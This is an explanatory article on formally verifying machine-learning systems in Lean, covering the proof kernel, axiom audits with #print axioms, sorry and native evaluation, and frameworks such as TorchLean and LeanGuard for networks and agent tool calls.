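# Formal verification of machine-learning systems in Lean, and auditing the axioms behind the proofs

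## Proof checkers, neural networks and what "verified" can mean

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or machine has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to processors, compilers and cryptographic code, and some now apply it to machine learning. Much of this newer work uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, and the software checks the proofs. A Lean theorem may rest on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A first step in judging a theorem is therefore an axiom audit, which finds every axiom the theorem depends on and compares them with a list of permitted ones. The audit is useful and takes little effort, but how much it leaves open depends on what Lean checks, what kind of thing a neural network is, and which of several claims people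 mean by "verified".

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a proof is an object, something like a data structure, whose form shows that the statement holds. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), illustrates this in the talk *Lean* with the statement that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd is therefore a pair consisting of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1. Supplying 2 instead of 1 gives an error, since 2·2 + 1 is 5.

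The kernel is the part of Lean that makes this decision. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put its size at about 8,000 lines of C++. It contains little besides the rules of Lean's logic. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing your own kernel, lists its parts: names, expressions, declarations, and the operations that work out an expression's type and decide whether two expressions are equal.

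To build a large proof object, users almost always write a script of tactics, which are programs that build the object for them. One tactic splits a goal into cases, another does arithmetic, and another simplifies expressions. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they build and rejects faulty proofs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) distinguishes the script from the low-level proof object and describes the de Bruijn criterion, a standard that a proof assistant meets if a small independent program can check its proof objects. Whoever writes that program doesn't have to trust the supplied proof at all.

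The same reasoning covers proofs by AI. In August 2026 a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude spent eleven days writing a Lean proof, about 13 million lines long, of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the humans involved wrote no Lean during the run except the one-line statement of the goal. One agent planned a step around a claim about modular functions that another agent showed to be false. Such mistakes only delay the proof, because the kernel rejects any step that fails. A sceptic needs to read the goal and the definitions it uses, but not all 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that an automatic comparison matched the goal to the version in Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean users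 maintain together.

The kernel is still software, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted. But a few thousand lines of code that many people examine are much safer to rely on than a language model's reasoning.

### Definitions, theorems, hypotheses and axioms

A Lean file consists of declarations, and different kinds of declaration carry very different weight. Three lines are enough to show the difference:

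```lean
def inRange (v : Nat) : Prop := v ≤ 30
axiom sensor (v : Nat) : inRange v
theorem slower (v w : Nat) (h : w ≤ v) : inRange w := Nat.le_trans h (sensor v)
```

The `def` line defines a new term. A speed v, here a natural number, is in range when it is at most 30. A definition makes no claim, so it cannot be false, but it can be the wrong definition, for instance if the vehicle's real limit is 20.

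The `theorem` line contains a claim, and the text after `:=` is the proof. The condition `h` is a hypothesis, which is part of the theorem's statement and restricts the claim to speeds w no greater than v. Anyone who uses the theorem must first show that their own w and v meet this condition.

Lean accepts the claim in the `axiom` line without a proof, and any later theorem can use it, as `slower` does.

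This particular axiom is false. Perhaps the author meant that a certain speedometer never shows more than 30, but the line covers every natural number, 31 included. Lean accepts it all the same. From `sensor` anyone can derive 31 ≤ 30, and from that contradiction any statement whatever. The kernel has made no error here, since `slower` really does follow from what stands above it. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns, a theorem that uses a custom axiom is valid only relative to that axiom. (Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, which are harmless.)

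If the author had deleted the axiom and written `inRange v` as a second hypothesis, the theorem would be the plainly true claim that a speed no greater than an in-range speed is also in range. Anyone applying it would have to prove that v is in range. Mathematically, the two versions make much the same assumption, but readers can see a hypothesis in the theorem's statement, whereas the axiom may be in another file and doesn't appear in the statement of `slower`.

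The specification is the formal statement of the property a system is meant to have. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the specification, but a human reader has to judge whether the specification captures what its author wanted.

### A trained network and three things to prove about it

Once training is over, a neural network is a fixed function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each possible label. In between come layers. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, which presents a framework for building and verifying networks inside Lean, write the most common kind of layer as

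$$\mathrm{Linear}_{W,b}(x)_i = b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A simple nonlinear step usually follows, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights in W and the constants in b are the network's parameters, and training sets them. We write θ for all the parameters together and $f_\theta$ for the function they determine.

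The mathematics involved is not mysterious, but neural networks are hard to verify. One difficulty is size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2026 round of the yearly competition for network-verification tools, where the networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Another difficulty is that the parameters come from training, so nobody chose them for reasons they could state, whereas a programmer can explain why each line of a sorting routine is there, and a proof can follow that explanation. "Recognises cats" also has no formal definition to prove a network against, so people prove narrower properties.

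One of these is that a label does not change when the input changes slightly, a property known as local robustness. Take an image $x_0$, a label $y$ and a small distance $\varepsilon$. The network is robust at $x_0$ if

$$\forall x,\quad \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; f_\theta(x)_y - \max_{j\neq y} f_\theta(x)_j > 0 .$$

The condition on the left holds when no pixel value of x differs from the corresponding value of $x_0$ by more than ε. The quantity on the right is the margin, which is the score of label y minus the highest score of any other label. LeanDojo's *Why Verification Matters*, a chapter of the TorchLean documentation, describes robustness in the same way, as a positive margin everywhere in a region of inputs. One benchmark in the competition uses images of 3,072 numbers and ε = 1/255, which is one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

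The formula covers only one image, so each image needs its own proof. It also doesn't address accuracy. The two networks in that benchmark label about 60% of the unmodified images correctly. If y is the label the network gives to $x_0$, an incorrect label can be as robust as a correct one.

For a network that steers something, the natural property is that the system stays in a safe region. Let x be the state of a drone (its position, tilt and velocities), let $\pi_\theta(x)$ be the network's command, and let F give the next state. The usual method is to look for a function V, zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, that falls at every step:

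$$V\big(F(x,\pi_\theta(x))\big) < V(x)\quad\text{for every } x\neq 0 \text{ in a region } X .$$

Let c be small enough that every state with V(x) < c lies inside X. A drone that starts in this set of states cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) proves a version of this result and also proves that the system converges to the target.

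With language models, the property tends to concern an action. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to issue a refund or change a booking. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places a Lean program between the model and its tools to check every proposed call against a policy. A shop's policy might allow an exchange only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. The paper proves that whenever the program returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy. The experiments use models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, but the proof concerns only the Lean program and involves none of those parameters.

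### Three meanings of "verified"

People could fairly call all of these systems verified and still mean quite different things by it.

"Verified" might mean that there is a theorem about a mathematical model. The $f_\theta$ in the robustness formula is a function on real numbers, with unlimited precision, and a proof of the formula is about that function. In control problems, the model also includes the surroundings. The task in one of the competition's smallest benchmarks, with 275 parameters, is to determine whether a controller for a quadrotor drone is stable. The benchmark represents the drone with a small neural network, which the designers trained to approximate the equations of flight, so a successful proof is about the controller combined with that approximation.

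Or they might mean that someone has proved a theorem about the program that runs. That program rounds its numbers, loads parameters from a file, rescales the image and sends the computation to a graphics processor. LeanDojo uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between the idealised network and the code. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for the wrong padding convention is still valid, but for a computation that nobody intended. The gap also affects the competition. When a tool reports an input that breaks a property, the organisers run the network on that input, and rounding alone can change the verdict if the input lies very close to the boundary. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe a separate category for such cases.

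More theorems can narrow the gap between the model and the compiled program, such as a theorem that both return the same value on every input. That theorem is different from robustness, and it would hold equally well for a network that gives every input the same label.

The third meaning is a claim about behaviour in the world, such as that the car will recognise stop signs or that the agent will not cheat customers. No Lean theorem can establish such a claim on its own, because stop signs and customers are not objects in Lean. Somebody has to add premises, for example that rain and stickers change a sign by at most ε.

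The experiments with LeanGuard give a rough idea of how far a theorem can be from a claim about behaviour. On simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents made none, as expected from the theorem. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the same episodes against the original policy in English. It found a violation in 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 5.6% of guarded ones (6.5% when the guard explained its refusals). The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate. But some violations should be expected in guarded episodes, since the Lean policy covers only the parts of the English policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

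### Proof and testing

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and examining the outputs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) says that this provides confidence, while proof provides a guarantee. For the images above, each of the 3,072 values can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, which gives up to 3³⁰⁷² variants of a single picture, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A billion tests would cover only a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker deliberately searches for variants that fool the network. A proof of the robustness formula covers all of them.

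This seems right for what the theorem covers. But tests exercise the whole program, including the parts nobody thought to model, and the slogan leaves out this advantage. The essay's own main example illustrates it. An AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original if the data is smaller than one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to fuzz the library, that is, to feed it many malformed inputs. In 105 million runs the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is remarkable for software of this kind. It did find two bugs elsewhere, neither of which contradicts the compression theorem. One crashes the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The other is a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every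 compiled Lean program depends on, and a 156-byte file was enough to trigger it.

Some teams therefore combine proofs with tests. Freer and Subramanian describe Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, which has a 1,700-line model in Lean and a 15,700-line production version in Rust. Amazon's engineers prove theorems about the model, and every night they run 100 million tests that compare the model with the production code. The Lean model exposed four bugs that testing had missed. The nightly tests are evidence, but not proof, that the theorems also apply to the production code.

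The faulty runtime code belonged to the trusted base, meaning everything that a verified claim depends on but the proof does not establish. The kernel is always in the trusted base. For a robust image classifier, the trusted base may also include the graphics processor's arithmetic and the parameter file. For LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues say that the facts the guard receives about orders and customers must be accurate and that no consequential call may bypass it. An axiom list includes some of these dependencies but omits many others, so a clean list is not enough to establish that a system deserves the word "verified". That requires identifying the whole trusted base for each theorem.

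## How Lean reports the axioms behind a theorem

Lean can work out one part of a theorem's trusted base without help. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, prints the theorem's transitive axioms, meaning every axiom that the proof uses directly or through any lemma or definition beneath it. For the law of the excluded middle, which states that for every proposition either it or its negation holds, the output is

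```
'excluded_middle' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Most theorems in Mathlib produce this list or part of it. Any other name in the brackets needs an explanation.

### The three standard axioms

Leaving out some technical arguments, The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* states the three like this:

```lean
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
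Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

The axiom `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal if they imply each other, so either can replace the other anywhere. For example, it makes "the margin is positive" equal to "label y scores higher than every other label". *Axioms and Computation*, a chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4, justifies the axiom by interpreting a false proposition as the empty set and a true one as a set with a single element. Two propositions that imply each other are then the same set.

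The axiom `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different things as the same, such as days 4 and 11 of a calendar, which fall on the same weekday. A relation `r` specifies which elements to identify, `Quot.mk r a` is the class containing `a`, and the axiom makes the classes of related elements equal. Lean's other quotient operations would still work if every element stayed in its own class, so only this axiom merges classes. It is uncontroversial because equivalence classes in ordinary set theory behave the same way. Mathlib builds the real numbers as classes of sequences of fractions, so Lean will normally list `Quot.sound` among the axioms behind a theorem about a network on real numbers.

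Quotients also give function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their weights, changes the parameters θ but none of the outputs, so the two networks are equal as functions. The proof of the principle takes the quotient of functions by the relation "agree on every input". All functions in a class give the same output on any given input, so the class itself can be applied to an input. If f and g are related, `Quot.sound` makes their classes equal. Applying f's class to every input gives back the function f, and likewise for g, so f and g are equal.

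`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type α has an element and returns an element of α. It gives no method for finding the element, so no program can compute it. Lean cannot compile a definition that uses choice to produce data, so the author has to mark it `noncomputable`. Proofs that use choice don't need this mark, because the compiler discards proofs. Most mathematicians accept the axiom because ordinary set theory includes a version of it and much of analysis and algebra needs it. Constructive mathematicians object that an existence proof should come with a method for finding the object.

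The excluded middle follows from choice by Diaconescu's theorem. Take any proposition p. Let U contain every proposition x such that x = True or p holds, and let V contain every x such that x = False or p holds. Neither collection is empty, so choice gives a member u of U and a member v of V. Either p holds, or u is True and v is False, in which case u ≠ v. But if p holds, both collections contain every proposition. They are then equal by extensionality, and choice gives the same member for equal collections, so u = v. So u ≠ v implies that p is false, and either p or its negation holds. The argument uses `propext` and function extensionality as well as choice, which is why the list above has three entries.

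The Lean Language Reference describes these axioms as known to be consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. Any such result has to assume that some other theory is consistent, in this case a strengthened set theory. The list is short partly because Lean builds much of its mathematics into the type system. When Boldt (2025) asked which theorems of arithmetic Lean can prove, David Sampson pointed out that Lean's definition of the natural numbers includes zero and the successor of each number, whereas Peano's arithmetic needs axioms for them. So a theorem that "does not depend on any axioms" still depends on the rules of Lean's logic.

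### `sorry` and false axioms

People rarely write a long proof from top to bottom. They sketch it and put `sorry` where a piece is missing, and Lean continues with a warning. Behind the placeholder is an axiom, which in simplified form is

```lean
sorryAx : α
```

for every type α. If α is a proposition, `sorryAx` supplies a proof of it, whether or not it is true. Lean also inserts this axiom after a tactic fails, so that it can go on checking the rest of the file. The entry `sorryAx` can therefore mean a deliberate gap or a broken proof. It appears only once in the list however many gaps there are, and the list doesn't include their locations.

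A custom axiom covers only the statement its author wrote, but if that statement is false the damage is just as great. The Lean Language Reference derives 2 = 5 from an axiom that asserts `False`, and any other false equation follows in the same way:

```lean
axiom bad_claim : False
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := bad_claim.elim
```

`False` is a proposition that Lean defines to have no proofs. One can draw a conclusion from a proof by considering each form the proof could take and reaching the conclusion in each case. `False` has no cases to consider, so any conclusion follows from a proof of it. The speedometer axiom `sensor` also makes every proposition provable, because the contradiction it leads to yields a proof of `False`.

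An axiom can also look reasonable and still contradict the standard ones. For example, reversing a list and then doubling each number gives the same result as doubling first and then reversing. In some languages, any function that works on lists with any type of element can replace reversal here, because it cannot inspect the type of the elements. Programmers call this principle parametricity. The Lean Language Reference shows that it is inconsistent as an axiom in Lean.

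The counterexample is a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged. Lean cannot compile this function, but `Classical.choice` lets us define it. Suppose a list has exactly one element, which is not a natural number, and a map g sends that element to 42. Applying g first gives [42], which the function then empties. Applying the function first changes nothing, and g then gives [42]. The parametricity axiom would make the two results equal, so [] = [42], and every statement follows from this contradiction. Lean cannot detect such a conflict when someone declares the axiom, so a person has to check every custom axiom together with the other axioms listed for the theorem.

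### How Lean computes the list

Lean keeps every declaration it has accepted in a table called the environment. Each entry has a name, a kind (axiom, definition, theorem and so on), a type and usually a body. For a theorem, the type is the statement and the body is the proof object. Proof objects refer to lemmas by name, so a program can find the axioms behind a theorem by following those names.

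The function behind the command is `Lean.collectAxioms`. The 2025 documentation of Lean shows that it keeps a set of the names already visited and an array of the axioms found so far, and that a recursive function called `collect` does the work. In outline:

```
collect(c):
    if c is in visited, stop
    add c to visited
    if c is an axiom, add c to axioms
    for every constant d in the type of c, and in its body if it has one:
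        collect(d)
```

The function keeps a set of the declarations it has visited, so it searches a lemma only once even if the lemma is used a thousand times. This matters for theorems that depend on many thousands of Mathlib declarations. The function has to search types as well as bodies because a theorem's statement may mention a definition that depends on an axiom.

Here is a toy image classifier that takes one number, the brightness x of a single pixel, and computes a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The first file contains the scores and some lemmas:

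```lean
-- Bounds.lean
def cat (x : Nat) : Nat := x + 511
def dog (x : Nat) : Nat := 2 * x

axiom pixel_max (x : Nat) : x ≤ 255

theorem dog_bound (x : Nat) (h : x ≤ 255) : dog x ≤ 510 := sorry
theorem dog_low (x : Nat) : dog x ≤ 510 := dog_bound x (pixel_max x)
```

A second file imports the first and proves that "cat" always wins:

```lean
-- Classifier.lean
import Bounds

theorem always_cat (x : Nat) : dog x < cat x :=
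  Nat.lt_of_le_of_lt (dog_low x) (Nat.le_add_left 511 x)
```

The proof of `always_cat` looks complete. The dog score is at most 510, the cat score is at least 511, and a library lemma combines the two facts. Running `#print axioms always_cat` starts the search. The steps below omit declarations from Lean's own library, none of which leads to an axiom here.

| Constant visited | Kind | What `collect` does |
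|---|---|---|
| `always_cat` | theorem | finds `dog` and `cat` in the statement and `dog_low` in the proof |
| `dog`, `cat` | definitions | finds only arithmetic |
| `dog_low` | theorem | finds `dog_bound` and `pixel_max` in the proof |
| `dog_bound` | theorem | finds `sorryAx` in the proof |
| `sorryAx` | axiom | adds it to the array |
| `pixel_max` | axiom | adds it to the array |

Lean sorts the names and prints

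```
'always_cat' depends on axioms: [pixel_max, sorryAx]
```

Someone who has only `Classifier.lean` open sees no sign of this. The editor puts blue double check marks beside `always_cat`, as it does beside any theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted. According to The Lean Language Reference, the marks mean that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Those axioms include `sorryAx` and `pixel_max`, so the marks are correct for `always_cat`. The warning about `sorry` appears at `dog_bound`, in the other file.

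In *detecting sorry*, Kevin Buzzard (2018) described a definition of an affine scheme, an object from algebraic geometry, that relied on a `sorry` several definitions down. He had expected the editor to show the `sorry`. Patrick Massot replied that building the whole project would produce a warning.

The two entries for `always_cat` need different repairs. The lemma `dog_bound` is true, since 2x is at most 510 when x is at most 255, and a short proof would remove `sorryAx`. The axiom `pixel_max` would remain, and it is false. So is `always_cat`, because at x = 1000 the dog score is 2000 and the cat score is 1511. The repair is to delete this axiom and add the hypothesis x ≤ 255 to `dog_low` and `always_cat`. The theorem is then true and `pixel_max` disappears from the list, but the assumption about pixels remains in the theorem's statement. The names in the list don't show which entry was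 harmless, so a reader has to check the statement of `pixel_max`, which `#check pixel_max` displays, and find the `sorry`.

Lean needs a separate command to report the axioms behind a proof because a claim such as "this proof does not use choice" cannot be proved in Lean itself. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, which allows the compiler to discard proofs. If one proof of a statement uses choice and another doesn't, the two are still equal, so no property that Lean's logic can express holds of one but not the other. The command therefore inspects the proof object from outside the logic. It is an ordinary program, and the kernel does not check its output.

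That program has had problems. In the discussion *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (Wieser, 2025), Thomas Zhu referred to an example with a `sorry` for which the collecting function returned an empty list, and nobody in the discussion established the cause. Lean's module system caused another problem because it hides the proofs of imported theorems. Robin Arnez explained in *theorem vs axiom elaborating difference* (Mayorov, 2026) that the imported theorems then look like axioms, so the search would have listed all of them. In February 2026 the command gave an error inside modules, which is safer than giving a wrong list. Lean's developers have since changed the function's code, and the current documentation still describes it as collecting every axiom that a constant transitively uses.

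### Native evaluation

Some statements are easiest to prove by calculation, such as that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Another might be that a program for checking a network's output bounds returns "true" on a particular network. Lean's `decide` tactic proves such statements by rewriting the expression, one rule at a time, until only the answer is left. The kernel does the same when it checks the proof. Mitra (2025), in *Proofs by computation*, calls this inefficient for heavy computations. The kernel has fast arithmetic for natural numbers, but Mario Carneiro, who wrote an independent checker for Lean, says in *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025) that the kernel's algorithm is otherwise hardly optimised.

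Native evaluation avoids the rewriting. The tactic `native_decide` runs the calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer, and the kernel never repeats the calculation. Compiled code works directly on machine numbers and arrays, so it can be far faster than an evaluator that manipulates symbolic expressions.

The trusted base therefore includes the compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, and the runtime, in which a 156-byte file caused a memory overflow. It also includes any faster code that library authors have told the compiler to use in place of a function's original definition. The `implemented_by` attribute substitutes another Lean function, and `extern` typically substitutes C code. Lean does not require a proof that the substitute agrees with the original definition. If the two differ on a single input, native evaluation on that input can "prove" a false statement, from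 which every other statement follows.

A third attribute, `csimp`, does require a theorem that the old and new functions are equal, but that theorem can itself depend on axioms. In an example from *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (Wieser, 2025), the theorem used a false custom axiom. The axiom list printed for the final result included the general compiler axiom but omitted the custom one.

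In the *Trusting native_decide* discussion, Niels Voss asked whether the replacements in Lean's core library were at least consistent with their definitions. Carneiro answered that they definitely were not, and gave input and output functions as an example. Proving the compiler correct would help, but Voss guessed that this might take tens of millions of dollars of labour. It would also be difficult because Lean produces the kernel's version of a function and the compiled version separately from a common source, which it does not save, so its finished files lack some of the information needed to compare the two. Jason Rute suggested using native evaluation as a first approximation and replacing it later with proofs that the kernel can check.

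The Lean Language Reference raises less concern about tactics that use native evaluation in a fixed way, such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers. An external solver finds the answer and supplies a certificate, which compiled Lean code then checks. Users have to trust the compiled checking code, but not the solver. The distinction seems reasonable because `bv_decide` runs the same checking code every time, and Lean's developers have vetted it, whereas `native_decide` runs whatever functions the user's statement contains, with any replacements the imported libraries have made.

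### How native evaluation appears in the list

The entries that reveal native evaluation depend on the version of Lean.

| Lean version | Entries for native evaluation |
|---|---|
| up to 4.28 | `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| 4.29 to 4.34 | one dedicated axiom for each computation by `native_decide` or `bv_decide`; the old axioms remain available but deprecated |
| 4.35 and later | one dedicated axiom for each computation; the old machinery is gone |

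Under the old system, two general axioms covered every computation. The Lean Language Reference gives their statements:

```lean
Lean.trustCompiler : True
Lean.ofReduceBool (a b : Bool) : Lean.reduceBool a = b → a = b
```

Both axioms are mathematically trivial, since `True` needs no assumption and `Lean.reduceBool a` is by definition `a`. But the kernel evaluated `Lean.reduceBool a` by running the compiled code for `a`, and it accepted the output as `b`. The axioms marked the proofs that relied on this evaluation. Until version 4.23, however, `collectAxioms` did not look for further axioms behind an axiom it had found, and The Lean Language Reference notes that the list for a `native_decide` proof could therefore lack `Lean.trustCompiler`.

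A larger complaint was that the labels were too general. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, argued that they stood for trust in the compiler and an unbounded set of compiler extensions, and so were useful only for confirming that a proof did not have them.

Version 4.29.0 came out on 27 March 2026, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026) describes the replacement under the heading "One Axiom per Native Computation". The tactic now runs the computation itself. If the answer is "true", it declares a new axiom stating that particular result, and the kernel no longer calls the compiler. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, showed the effect on the list for a theorem called `bv_axiomCheck`:

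```
before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
after:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

Readers can now inspect exactly which results a proof takes from compiled code. If a theorem `bigSum` uses `native_decide` to prove that a sum equals 500,500, the command `#check bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1` displays the equation that Lean accepted. The proof still requires about as much trust as before, because neither the equation nor its name identifies the replaced functions that ran. If one of those functions gave a wrong answer, the new axiom is false.

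The change can also mislead people who use old audit scripts, because from version 4.29 a script that rejects only `Lean.trustCompiler` will pass proofs in which the standard tactics use native evaluation. The script must also look for `_native` in axiom names. On versions 4.29 to 4.34, it should still check for `Lean.trustCompiler`, because a user could call the old functions directly. A script that permits only the three standard axioms avoids the problem on every version, and a project can enforce that list in its build.

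### Axioms that a proof did not need

An axiom list describes one particular proof. Another proof of the same theorem may use fewer axioms. Parsa (2025), in *Omega adds unnecessary axioms*, found this while trying to define the real numbers. The definition turned out to depend on `Classical.choice`, and Arshak Parsa traced the dependence to library lemmas that `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, had proved. One of these lemmas says that a + b = b exactly when a = 0. Parsa compared three proofs of it:

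| Proof | Axioms |
|---|---|
| the library's, by `omega` | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` |
| splitting the "exactly when" into two directions, then `omega` on each | `propext`, `Quot.sound` |
| by hand | `propext` |

All three proofs establish the same fact about natural numbers, so it would be odd to trust the first less. Lean also lists all three standard axioms for any proof that uses the excluded middle, even if the theorem has another proof that doesn't use it.

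Counting axioms is a poor way to compare theorems. The list for `always_cat` is shorter than the one for the library's arithmetic lemma, yet `always_cat` is false. The extra standard axioms matter mainly to people who want constructive proofs, who may have to write those proofs by hand. In reply to Parsa, Henrik Böving said that Lean's core team does not see the extra axioms as a problem and usually does not think removing them is worth the time.

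## Describing a neural network inside Lean

The toy classifier needed one line of Lean for each of its two scores, `cat` and `dog`. A real image classifier may have millions of parameters, and its designers usually wrote it in Python with a library such as PyTorch. Before proving a theorem about it, someone has to write a Lean definition of the function the network computes. Every theorem about the network depends on that definition, which does not appear in any axiom list.

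### Tensors and layers

Networks operate on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A grey image is a tensor with two dimensions, and a batch of colour images has four (image, colour, row and column). PyTorch works out shapes while the program runs, so a mismatch may crash the program late or go unnoticed. In TorchLean, George and colleagues make the shape part of the tensor's type. Slightly simplified, the definition is

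```lean
inductive Shape where
  | scalar
  | dim (n : Nat) (s : Shape)

def Tensor (α : Type) : Shape → Type
  | .scalar  => α
  | .dim n s => Fin n → Tensor α s
```

Here α is the type of the entries, and `Fin n` is the type of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. A vector of length 3 is a function that takes an index below 3 and returns a number. A 2 × 3 matrix is a function that takes an index below 2 and returns such a vector.

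This unusual way of storing numbers makes proofs easy. To prove that a + b = b + a for tensors, one proves it for single numbers and then applies that result to each entry, without having to work out that row 1, column 2 is position 5 in a flat array. Execution is slower, because repeated training updates build up long chains of nested functions. To avoid this, TorchLean can rebuild a tensor as an ordinary array with the same entries.

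A layer is a function between two tensor types. A linear layer with n inputs and m outputs, which adds constants b of shape m to weighted sums with weights W of shape m × n, has the type

$$\mathrm{Linear}_{W,b} : \mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(n) \to \mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(m) .$$

Suppose W has the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 1), b is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4, 5). The outputs are 1 + 3 + 0 + 10 = 14 and 0 + 0 − 4 + 5 = 1. If x had four entries, Lean would reject the file with a type error before running anything.

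Layers compose only if their shapes match. The quickstart model in TorchLean's README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, is a linear layer from 2 numbers to 8, a ReLU, and a linear layer from 8 numbers to 1. If the last layer took 9 numbers, Lean would reject the model. Shape checking doesn't catch a square weight matrix that has been transposed by mistake, because a square matrix and its transpose have the same type.

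### The graph and its meaning

TorchLean turns a model into a computation graph, which is a list of nodes. Each node has an operation, an output shape and a list of parents, which are the earlier nodes whose values it uses. Here is a graph with three nodes and a single input x:

| Node | Operation | Value at x = 2 | Range for x between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3x − 3 | 3 | [0, 3] |
| v₂ | ReLU(v₁) | 3 | [0, 3] |
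| v₃ | v₁ + v₂ | 6 | [0, 6] |

The last node adds a layer's input to its output, as many image networks do. Parents always come earlier in the list (a topological order), so Lean can evaluate the nodes from top to bottom, and the evaluation always finishes. The resulting function is the graph semantics, written ⟦G⟧.

One graph has several such functions, one for each type of number. Over the real numbers, ⟦G⟧ is the function that mathematicians reason about. Over 32-bit floats, it rounds after each operation. Over intervals, it gives ranges like those in the last column, which TorchLean uses to prove bounds on outputs. All of these functions come from the same list of nodes, so nobody has to rewrite the network for each purpose, but a theorem about one function doesn't automatically hold for another.

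The list form also gives proofs a standard structure. The user proves a property for each kind of operation, then extends it to every graph by induction, adding one node at a time. However, each graph is finite and fixed, so for a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, the user has to choose a length and write out that many copies of the repeated step. A theorem about the resulting graph covers texts of that length.

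The translation from model to graph could contain errors. George and colleagues prove that, for a restricted class of programs without gradients, the program and its graph return the same value or the same error on every input. They leave the proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

### The export gap

Most networks are trained outside Lean. A typical team trains a network in PyTorch, exports it to ONNX, a file format for exchanging networks, and gives the ONNX file to a verifier. The product may still run the PyTorch program, or a version that a compiler has optimised for a particular chip. In that case, the verifier proves a property of a different artefact from the one users depend on.

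Exporters often trace a program by running it once on a sample input and recording the operations. If the program brightens dark photographs before classifying them, but the sample photograph is bright, the exported file will lack the brightening step, and a robustness proof will cover a network without it. ONNX also has several versions of its operators, so a file's meaning depends on which version it declares and how each tool implements that version.

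Errors of this sort can be hard to notice because the output looks normal. One example from George and colleagues involves broadcasting, the convention by which a library repeats a small tensor to match a larger one. Let $X_{ij}$ be the score of label j for image i. The program should add a constant $b_j$ for each label:

$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij} + b_j .$$

Suppose two images both have scores (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). The correct sums are (1, 2) for both images, so the second label wins. If the program repeats b along the wrong axis, it adds 0 to both scores of the first image and 2 to both scores of the second. The results are (1, 0) and (3, 2), so the first label wins for both. The program still runs, because Y is a 2 × 2 array either way. In TorchLean, broadcasting is an explicit operation with its own type, which exposes the mistake if the batch size differs from the number of labels. In this example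 both are 2, so the types match, and distinguishing the two versions requires a theorem or a test about the entries of Y.

Their other example is a leaking attention mask. Language models use attention to combine information from different positions in a text:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V,M) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d} + M\right)V .$$

The matrices Q, K and V are computed from the tokens, which are the words or word fragments that the model processes, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask M contains 0 where a position may use another and −∞ where it may not, and softmax turns −∞ into a weight of 0. A model that predicts the next token must not use later positions. If the mask is off by one, the model can use the token it is supposed to predict. It will then do very well in training but badly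 when it generates text, because the next token does not exist yet at that point. A proof about a graph with the correct mask would not apply to a model with the wrong one.

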